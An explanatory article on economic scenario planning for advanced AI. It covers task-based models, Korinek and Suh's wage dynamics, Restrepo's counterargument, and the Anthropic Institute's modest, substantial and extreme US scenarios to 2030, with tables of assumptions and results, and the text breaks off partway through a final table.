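# Scenarios for economic disruption from advanced AI and their use in policy planning

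## What an economic scenario for AI is and what it varies

An economic scenario for AI is an internally consistent account of one way advanced AI could change jobs, wages, growth and public finances. Scenario writers make assumptions, such as how much work AI can do and how fast firms adopt it, and work out what would follow. They usually write several scenarios together so that planners can check whether a budget, benefit system or training scheme would cope with each. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter urging policymakers to prioritise research into AI's likely economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

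### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "unemployment will be 6 percent in 2030", which anyone can check in 2030. A conditional forecast makes a narrower claim, such as "if AI does a fifth of all office work by 2030, unemployment will be 6 percent." If AI does only a twentieth of office work by then, nobody can tell whether that claim was right. A scenario describes the "if" and explains how its parts fit together. Showing that a scenario is unlikely doesn't refute it, though a critic can fairly object that its parts contradict each other.

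In practice, readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast. Authors run their assumptions through a model that produces, say, an unemployment rate for 2030, and readers remember the rate but forget the assumptions. To prevent this, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, states that its scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them".

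There is a case for leaving out the probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, describes situations in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to put on its key variables, or how to value the possible results. AI fits at least the first two descriptions; Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of its effect on productivity span orders of magnitude. A policy designed to be ideal for one best guess may fail if that guess is wrong. RAND's researchers recommend looking for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many futures, and adjusting it as information comes in.

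Putting a probability on a scenario is also technically difficult. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, recounts an argument by Dessai and Hulme that because the number of possible futures is infinite, the chance of any exact path is practically zero. A scenario can only be more or less likely than another, and only when each stands for a cluster of similar futures. Planners still have to judge likelihood, because how much to spend on preparing for mass unemployment depends on how likely it is. A finance ministry that gives three scenarios equal attention has implicitly made such a judgement.

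Scenario planning came out of Cold War military planning. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, worked through how a nuclear war might unfold and what would help people survive it. Pierre Wack brought it into business at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, where it was credited with helping the company anticipate both of that decade's oil shocks.

### Work as a collection of tasks

Many AI scenarios rest on a task-based model, in which a job is a set of tasks and either people or capital (which includes AI) can do each one. Suppose a bookkeeper's forty-hour week divides evenly into ten tasks. AI automates three of them by taking over all the work of entering receipts, matching payments and sending reminders. It augments four others, such as drafting the monthly accounts, which the bookkeeper still does but in three hours each instead of four. Three tasks, including meetings with clients,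 stay the same. The bookkeeper also has a new task, which is to spend four hours checking what the AI has entered.

The same clients now take 28 hours instead of 40, so a firm with ten bookkeepers could serve them with seven. It could also keep all ten if lower fees brought in about 43 percent more business. Employment therefore depends as much on demand as on the task count. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives examples of both outcomes. Hand-weavers' jobs and wages collapsed after the mechanised loom spread. Healthcare, education and software may keep or add jobs, because people seem to want much more of all three than they can now afford.

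Tawil also points out that the tasks in a job cannot always be cleanly separated. A financial manager could leave the spreadsheet model to AI and make only the investment decision, but may want to work through the model to understand its assumptions. Estimates that add up automatable tasks will therefore tend to overstate how many jobs firms can cut.

The bookkeeping example also helps explain some of the measures used in scenarios. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it grows when output rises faster than those inputs. If the bookkeeping firm serves more clients with the same staff but spends heavily on computing, its TFP rises by less than its output per worker. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It falls when fees that once paid for data entry pay for software instead.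 Korinek and colleagues put the US labour share at 60 percent and assume TFP growth of 1 percent a year without AI. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It matters because the standard unemployment count excludes people who have given up looking, so unemployment can stay flat while fewer people work.

### The assumptions

Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five quantities, then add how hard it is to change occupation, how slowly wages adjust and how much capital is supplied. Adding policy, and including wage adjustment in the row on changing occupation, gives a list that works for most scenario sets.

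| Assumption | What varies | What it does to wages or jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The share of tasks AI is able to do | Higher capability puts more jobs at risk and creates more output to share |
| Diffusion | How widely people use AI on those tasks | Slow diffusion gives workers time to move; fast diffusion bunches the job losses together |
| Gain per task | The cost saving each time someone uses AI | Large gains tend to raise average wages; small gains leave little to offset lost work |
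| Automation or augmentation | Whether AI replaces the worker on a task or helps | Automation shifts pay from workers to owners of capital; augmentation keeps a person on the task |
| New tasks | Work for people that did not exist before | New tasks offset some of the displacement and support wages |
| Ease of changing occupation | How quickly displaced workers find other work, and how far wages adjust | Slow moves and rigid wages turn displacement into unemployment |
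| Supply of capital | How readily investors add machines and data centres | Plentiful capital passes more of the gain to wages; scarce capital passes it to owners |
| Policy | Taxes, benefits, training, licensing rules | Policy can slow adoption, help workers to move, or redistribute income |

AI's economic effect is the product of capability, diffusion and gain per task. Suppose AI can do half of an economy's tasks, people use it a fifth of the times they could, and each use saves 30 percent of the cost. AI then does a tenth of the work, and the saving is 3 percent of the wage bill. Two economists who agree about what AI can do can therefore predict very different effects because they disagree about diffusion.

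In this model, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about the same amount whether AI automates or augments, but the gain goes to different people. When a machine takes over a task, all the pay for that task moves to capital, even if the machine is barely cheaper than the worker, a case economists call "so-so automation". If capital is also scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and average wages may fall even though the economy has grown. Korinek and Suh have worked out formally when automation lowers wages.

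Policy differs from the other variables because planners use it in two ways. It can be part of the scenario, as when strict licensing in medicine and law holds back adoption, or it can be the thing they want to test. Mixing the two causes problems. For example, planners can't use a benign scenario that already includes a successful retraining programme to find out whether retraining works.

### Where things stood in late 2026

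The AI capability scores in Tawil's paper date from March 2026. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of work tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, expert judges rated the output of the company's GPT-5.4 at least as good as human work 83 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that can take several days, the best system matched human quality on only about 4 percent of projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so neither score reflects the best current systems.

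Many organisations use AI, but it is hard to tell how deeply. *AI and the Future of Work*, the preliminary findings of a task force that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) runs with the chipmaker Nvidia, cites a 2025 global survey in which 88 percent of organisations reported using AI. That figure is of little use to a planner trying to estimate diffusion in the sense that matters for the arithmetic above. Tawil notes that the main US government survey has a similar weakness, because the Census Bureau asks firms only whether they use AI, not how much or for what.

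*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on employment. It uses payroll records up to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, and finds no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose about 6 percent after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 percent shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

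Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, since separations fell as well. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with the work. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI as a cause, because high interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom would not obviously produce it.

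Brynjolfsson and colleagues say clearly that they have not estimated a causal effect. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Employment of young workers fell about 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this difference to about 9 points. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduate jobs, or that AI is hurting graduate jobs in particular, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

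Other researchers find a similar pattern in different data. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively looked much like employment at other firms.

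By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in US graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Including graduates who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no statistically significant rise. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, a San Francisco Fed note, found no drop in job postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI, though they looked at total postings and could have missed drops in particular occupations.

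These results conflict less than they seem. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the payrolls of exposed occupations but is not unemployed. The evidence supports a slowdown in hiring young people for exposed work, with AI a plausible but unproven cause. It does not support claims that AI has already raised unemployment across the economy. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Richmond Fed, gives a rough upper limit on AI's contribution to the decline since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed Americans leave unemployment. The rate fell most for workers in highly exposed occupations who are strongly attached to the labor force, and they account for at most about a third of the overall decline.

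### Why quiet totals settle so little

This is partly because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in late 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed workers lowers total employment by at most about 0.6 percent, which ordinary growth elsewhere easily offsets.

The share of work AI does is the share of tasks it can do multiplied by how often people use it for them. If AI can do 10 percent of tasks and people use it on 10 percent of occasions, it does 1 percent of the work. If both rise to 50 percent, it does 25 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that capability and diffusion each follow an S-shaped curve, slow at the start and then steep, so mild and severe paths both begin with years in which little happens. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.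 They conclude that the small effects in the data so far may reflect either a modest path or the very beginning of an extreme one.

A steadily widening gap for young workers doesn't distinguish between the scenarios, since it would also appear if AI permanently changed entry-level hiring and did little else. SCSP's task force warns that employment and productivity figures lag behind changes in the work itself. A government that relies on the national unemployment rate will probably learn late which path it is on. Hiring rates in exposed occupations and measures of how intensively firms use AI should change earlier.

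### Three camps and what divides them

Because the totals are so uninformative, people rely on their assumptions. Tawil sorts the American debate into three camps. The alarmed, who include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work over roughly the next decade. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect change over several decades. The excited, who include the investor Marc Andreessen, think AI will create more opportunities for human work than it removes.

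People who expect AI to disrupt the economy quickly and those who expect slower change disagree about how fast models will improve and how fast firms will adopt them. The first group expects investment and the automation of AI research to keep improving models. They think employers will adopt AI quickly because the savings are large; top American lawyers, for example, often bill more than $1,000 an hour. The second group replies that models still fail unpredictably, and that even a system that is right 99 percent of the time may need someone to check all of its work. They add that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to make full use of electricity. The argument about slow adoption has held up better than the argument about unreliable models, because the latter relies on test scores from systems that developers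 have already replaced.

The alarmed and the excited disagree about whether new tasks and demand will keep people employed. The excited can accept that AI will progress quickly and still expect plenty of work, because cheaper services leave people with money to spend elsewhere and new businesses need staff. History supports them, since 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. One study Tawil cites also found that Finnish firms which adopted industrial automation increased employment by 23 percent. The alarmed answer that earlier machines left people other work to do, whereas AI may learn new tasks about as fast as firms invent them. Nobody has good evidence on whether AI will learn that fast, though this probably matters more than anything else in the dispute.

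The labels describe arguments better than they describe people. Tawil places Erik Brynjolfsson among the excited, in a subgroup that thinks job growth is possible if institutions steer AI towards helping workers, yet the alarmed rely on an earlier version of Brynjolfsson's payroll study. Different camps could also be right at different times. Slow adoption might make the patient look correct for years, until a research breakthrough removes the main obstacle and the change happens suddenly.

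## Korinek and Suh: when automation raises wages and when it lowers them

Once machines can do most of people's work, wages depend partly on how many tasks are left for people and partly on how many machines there are. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built a task-based model in which automation first raises wages and later lowers them, though investment in new machines can delay or prevent the fall. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. Their model is deliberately simple and describes no particular country. Korinek and colleagues later built a separate model calibrated to the United States up to 2030.

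### Tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh break work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, making slides, working out what a student is asking and noticing who looks lost. They rank these tasks by how much computing power ("compute") a machine needs to do them. This ranking often differs from how hard the tasks feel to people. Adding up a spreadsheet takes a machine almost no compute, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot.

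Machines can do every task ranked below a certain limit, and only people can do the tasks above it. The limit rises exponentially as computing improves. The number of tasks each advance automates depends on how many lie just above the limit.

In this model the list of small tasks is fixed, so new tasks can't offset displacement. Korinek and Suh defend this strong assumption by arguing that a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines the old abilities of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If this is right, new jobs protect wages only when they require abilities that machines still lack.

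The economy combines all the tasks into output. As long as people do only the tasks that machines can't, output is

Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is output, K is capital (machines, including computers) and L is labour.
- A is total factor productivity (TFP).
- Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another.

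Korinek and Suh set σ below 1, which means that doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another. A restaurant that can cook ten times as many meals gains little if it can't serve them. With σ at 0.5, the value they use in their simulations, the formula simplifies to Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L). The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output.

### A worked example

In the table below, A and L are both 1. The first four rows show the formula's results as automation advances and capital stays at 4 units. The last two show the results with 8 units of capital.

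| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 70% | 4 | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 80% | 8 | 8.3 | 2.78 | 33% |
| 100% | 8 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 11% |

When no tasks are automated, people do all the work and the machines are idle. When machines take over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and the wage rises to 2.56. The wage peaks when about 55 percent of tasks are automated and then falls, although output keeps growing.

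Automation has two opposing effects on wages. Machines are plentiful at first, so using them for another task raises output a lot and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. This productivity effect raises wages. The displacement effect lowers them, because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks, and it gets stronger as automation proceeds. Reducing the human share of tasks from 50 to 40 percent leaves a quarter more labour for each remaining task, while reducing it from 20 to 10 percent leaves twice as much.

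When 80 percent of tasks are automated, labour stops being scarce. Each automated task gets five units of capital and each human task gets five units of labour, so an extra person is worth no more than an extra machine. If automation goes further, some people do tasks that machines can also do. Output becomes A × (K + L), and a unit of labour and a unit of capital each earn A.

The economy reaches this point when Φ equals K/(K + L), however strongly tasks depend on each other. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines do roughly 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent.

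### The race between automation and capital

In reality capital would grow beyond 4 units. The return on a unit rises from 0.16 to 1 between the second and fourth rows of the table, which gives people a strong reason to save and build more machines. With 8 units, the wage at 80 percent automation is 2.78, higher than any wage with 4. Extra machines raise the value of the tasks that only people can do. Once no such tasks remain, as in the last row, the wage is 1 with any amount of capital.

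Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep labour scarce. Korinek and Suh prove that the path of wages lies between two extremes. If capital never grows, wages rise and then fall, as in the example. If capital adjusts instantly, wages keep rising until the last task is automated and then immediately fall to A.

Korinek and Suh also work out how fast automation can go in the long run without lowering wages, if some tasks always remain for people. The limit depends on how fast capital can grow, which is at most (A − ρ − δ)/η a year, where A is productivity, ρ is how much households discount the future, δ is how fast machines wear out and η is how strongly households prefer steady consumption. The paper's values (A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2) give 18 percent a year.

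If the share of human-only tasks shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, machines are added too slowly to keep labour scarce, and wages fall to A. In this model, slowing automation can therefore help or hurt workers, depending on its starting speed.

In the middle range, wages rise but output grows faster, so the labour share falls towards zero. (The paper formally states that the labour share rises to one, but the growth rates it gives imply the opposite.) A finance ministry that relies on taxing wages could then see its tax base shrink as a share of the economy even while workers get richer.

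### Four simulated scenarios

Korinek and Suh's main scenarios differ in whether human work has an upper limit on its complexity. If the human brain is a finite computer, there should be a limit, and machines will eventually pass it. Without a limit, people can always move to harder work. The scenario with no limit can also represent a social choice, since a country might decide that judges and priests must be human.

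| Scenario | Range of task complexity | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | Human-only tasks shrink by 1 percent a year | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | Complete in 20 years | Growth settles at 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | Complete in 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
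| Bout of automation | Large bounded part plus an unbounded tail | Very fast at first, then slow | Surges while capital catches up, then slows | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

All four scenarios start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. Putting these values into the formula gives an initial wage of about 1.4. The collapse lowers it to 0.5, so workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay.

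The growth rates are less reliable than the direction of wages. The 18 percent growth rate follows from setting A at 0.5; setting A at 0.3 gives 8 percent. The dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Counted from then, the aggressive scenario had wages collapsing in about 2026, which hasn't happened. That could mean the technology is advancing more slowly than in the scenario, or that firms are slow to adopt it. The model doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because firms in it automate a task as soon as the technology and capital are available.

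The "bout of automation" scenario may be the most useful for planners. AI might automate most office work within a few years and leave a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate or that people choose to keep. Wages would collapse and then recover, and governments would need to provide large but temporary support. In the first years, this would look much like the aggressive scenario, in which the fall in wages is permanent.

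The model leaves out much of what would make falling wages painful. Everyone finds work at the going wage, so nobody is unemployed. A single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so its income from capital more than makes up for the fall in its wage. People who own no capital would not have that income.

Korinek and Suh also consider a version of their model in which workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Machines become able to do everything the less skilled workers can do first. Pay can then rise without limit for a shrinking group of the most skilled workers, while everyone else earns A.

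A government could restrict automation to protect wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, Korinek and Suh calculate that a planner who wants the fastest wage growth would let automation run freely for 14 years and then restrict it. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would lose a little output at first and eventually almost everything it could have produced. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) describes another remedy, letting output grow and giving a small part of the gain to the workers who lose. In principle that leaves everyone better off, though Korinek warns that the politics may be difficult.

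### Scarce resources and automated research

Two extensions change the outlook for wages in opposite directions. In the first, production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of national income. Even with an unbounded range of tasks and slow automation, wages now peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Because the resource is fixed, extra machines add less and less output, so investors eventually stop building more, and capital no longer grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

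The simulation holds productivity fixed, which rules out learning to use less of the scarce mineral, so its wage peak probably comes too early. Still, it shows how much the optimistic scenario depends on capital growing without limit. Korinek distinguishes today's shortages from permanent ones. An advanced Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, but factories can make more of them, while the supply of land is fixed. Wages could therefore fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food even as computers and robots get cheaper.

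In the second extension, AI automates research as well as production, so productivity grows faster. Once labour is no longer scarce, the wage still can't drop below A, but A is now rising. Workers can end up much better paid even though their share of income keeps falling. In the simulation, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite shortly after year 10. That can't happen in reality, and Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to slow such growth eventually. They didn't model automated research and scarce resources together, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

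### Restrepo's more hopeful result

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo's chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, seems to contradict the wage collapse. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, even though the labour share falls to zero.

Restrepo assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, and that total compute grows without limit. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, need not. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it would waste compute.

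From then on, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute needed to replace them. Suppose replacing an engineer takes 10 units of compute, each of which could produce $12,000 a year elsewhere. The engineer then earns $120,000 a year. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead, and one who offered less would lose the engineer to a competitor. Building more data centres doesn't change the amount of compute needed or what each unit can produce, so the engineer's pay stays the same while the economy grows. Supplementary work that stays human pays less than the compute to replace it would cost, because otherwise firms would automate it.

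The labour share then falls as compute grows. If all workers together are equivalent to 100 units of compute and data centres hold another 100, workers receive half of all income. If data centres grow to 10,000 units, workers receive about 1 percent.

To show that total wages don't fall, Restrepo imagines moving a representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce exactly as people did before it arrived. They would earn at least their old wages there. In an efficient market nobody can gain by such a move, so they must already earn at least as much outside the zone.

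The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute and no automation. In the worked example above, that is the first row, where the wage is 1, and full automation brings the wage back to 1. Korinek and Suh start partway through automation, when existing machines have already made labour scarce and well paid, so they compare a wage near the top of the hump with the wage under full automation.

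Korinek and Suh's starting point is more relevant to policy planning today. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object that it is unclear whether workers gain when the economy moves from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The thought experiment is also harder to apply to today's economy, because workers who retreated to a zone with 2026 technology would need land, energy and machines, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails when production needs other scarce resources, but expects AGI to expand the supply of many of them.

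A smaller difference between the two models favours Restrepo's. Korinek and Suh's model assumes that a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally productive in every automated task. Restrepo's lets the compute needed to replace a person vary from task to task, so people can specialise in the tasks where they save the most compute. Wages can then end up above their level before automation, though they can still fall from today's level.

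Restrepo's account of the transition includes a similar wage collapse. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay for a skill can stay high until AI can do the last task that requires it, and then drop suddenly. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and AI's capabilities to limit the automation of others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, because annual improvement in the performance of standard processors slowed from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2018. Slower growth in compute would give workers more time, and could make the transition matter more than its end point.

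The papers also differ on runaway growth. In Restrepo's model automated science speeds up growth but produces no explosion, because compute grows at a fixed rate that the rest of the economy doesn't affect. In Korinek and Suh's model, extra output is invested in more machines, which then produce more output and more discoveries.

Neither model supports the common claim that comparative advantage will protect wages. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Korinek argues that the principle guarantees some gain from trade but does not determine how large a share people will get. Horses, for example, still have a comparative advantage over engines in some sense, but this did not preserve their economic value.

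### From the model to policy advice

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, turned an early version of this work into advice for governments. It keeps business as usual and the two AGI scenarios but drops the bout of automation. Korinek gave each scenario a more than 10 percent chance but stressed the uncertainty. The number is a personal judgement and doesn't show which scenario is most likely, but a 10 percent chance that wages collapse within five years would justify some preparation.

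Korinek argues that governments should prepare for all the scenarios, as an investor diversifies a portfolio. They should stress-test taxes, benefits and financial rules against each scenario and reform whatever would fail. He suggests introducing a small basic income early and expanding it if wages fall, so that the payment system already exists when people need it.

The article also recommends that teams of experts regularly update the odds of each scenario using AI test scores, investment in AI, adoption by firms, and productivity and labour-market data. In the simulations, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, so early wage growth would not show which one is under way. That is a reason to watch the first three indicators most closely.

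Korinek's advice isn't a usable plan because it doesn't specify how large the basic income should be, which indicator should trigger an increase and at what level, or who would pay for it. The model can't supply these details because it has no government budget and no households without capital. The Joint Vienna Institute, which trains public officials, presents the same scenarios in its slides for *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024). In December 2025, the IMF held its own scenario exercise with a University of Virginia initiative, according to the IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*. Officials have therefore been exposed to the approach, but neither document is evidence that a government changed a tax or a benefit because of it.

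## The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for the US economy to 2030

Korinek and Suh's theory describes which way wages would move in an imaginary economy. In September 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory at the Anthropic Institute applied the same task-based approach to the United States. They modeled three scenarios up to the start of 2030: modest, substantial and extreme change. Their baseline is an economy without AI, in which GDP grows 2 percent a year and unemployment stays at 3.8 percent.

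### Workers, capital, wages and job search

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent, and those in all other occupations, such as construction and driving. AI can do only cognitive tasks, and it takes on work one piece at a time, so a law firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it.

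Automation also needs machines, and investors fund more of them only if the return rises. In the model, a one-percentage-point rise in the annual return from its 6.5 percent baseline increases capital by about 26 percent. If investors responded less strongly, less of the gain would reach wages.

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the going wage. A big enough pay cut would keep everyone employed, but pay adjusts slowly. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of this adjustment happens in a year. In the meantime, firms don't replace people who leave, and if that isn't enough, they lay others off.

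Ordinary turnover can absorb a large fall in employment if it is gradual. In a normal month about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs, or more than 7 percent a year. In the substantial scenario cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent over three and a half years, slowly enough that firms would need few layoffs, if any. Workers would mostly notice fewer openings, much as young Americans in exposed occupations seem to now. In the extreme scenario it falls by 21.5 percent, mostly after 2027, which is too fast for turnover to cover.

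People who leave cognitive jobs look for work in both groups, but changing group is hard. Between 2010 and 2019, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in the other group. The model therefore sets search outside a worker's own group to be 17 percent as effective as search within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. They reason that managers and professionals change group much less often than sales and office staff, and that moving is probably harder when many people try at once. They say nobody can estimate the figure precisely, because AI hasn't yet displaced many workers.

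### The inputs

| Input | Evidence so far | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks: share of all tasks within AI's reach | 0.14 in mid-2026 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion: share of those tasks people actually do with AI | 0.10 in mid-2026 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log gain each time AI does or helps with a task | 0.30 to 0.45 in trials and leading firms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
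| Automation share of AI use | About half in chat, three quarters through the programming interface | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks for people per automated task | About 0.5 from 1987 to 2017 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own group | 0.17 from 2010 to 2019 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A log gain of 0.30 means 35 percent more output for the same cost, since e^0.30 is 1.35. A gain of 0.45 means 57 percent more, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles output. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the country's work that AI performs in 2030, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario.

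The 2030 values are assumptions, and the starting values are rough. The 0.14 is based on how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in late 2025, as a proxy for all AI use. The 0.10 is a judgement. Census surveys found 18 percent of firms using AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because those firms use it for only some of their work.

Under the starting values, AI does 1.4 percent of US work in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires that share to grow twentyfold in three and a half years. Jack Clark, head of the Anthropic Institute, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than most people assume, according to Fortune. The same article cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 percent. This small rise is weak evidence against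 fast diffusion, because firms that already pay could still use AI far more.

Korinek expects data on AI capabilities, diffusion and productivity to show within a year or two which path the economy is on (Brown, 2026, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Axios). Other economic shocks could make the data harder to interpret.

### Results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
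|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity (TFP), compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
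| Cognitive wage, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the 1990s technology boom, and the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is higher than after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate peaked just below 10 percent.

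Wages rise outside cognitive work because demand grows for work that AI can't do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects go ahead and demand for builders grows. Displaced office workers are slow to move into these jobs, so builders' pay rises.

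In the substantial scenario, knowledge workers would earn nearly 6 percent more in 2030 than in mid-2026, after inflation. Anthropic's page describes their wages as flat, but they are flat only compared with the no-AI path, on which wages grow 1.67 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, their pay actually falls, by about 6 percent.

### Checking the productivity gain by hand

Korinek and colleagues give an approximation that needs only a calculator:

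TFP gain ≈ labour share × (affected tasks × diffusion × log gain + ideas gain)

The ideas gain is the small amount that extra research adds by 2030. The formula includes the labour share, 0.6, because AI lowers costs only on work that people used to do. The result is a log change, which the table below converts to a percentage.

| Scenario | Calculation | By hand | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.0007) = 0.008 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
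| Substantial | 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.0020) = 0.034 | 3.4% | 3.1% |
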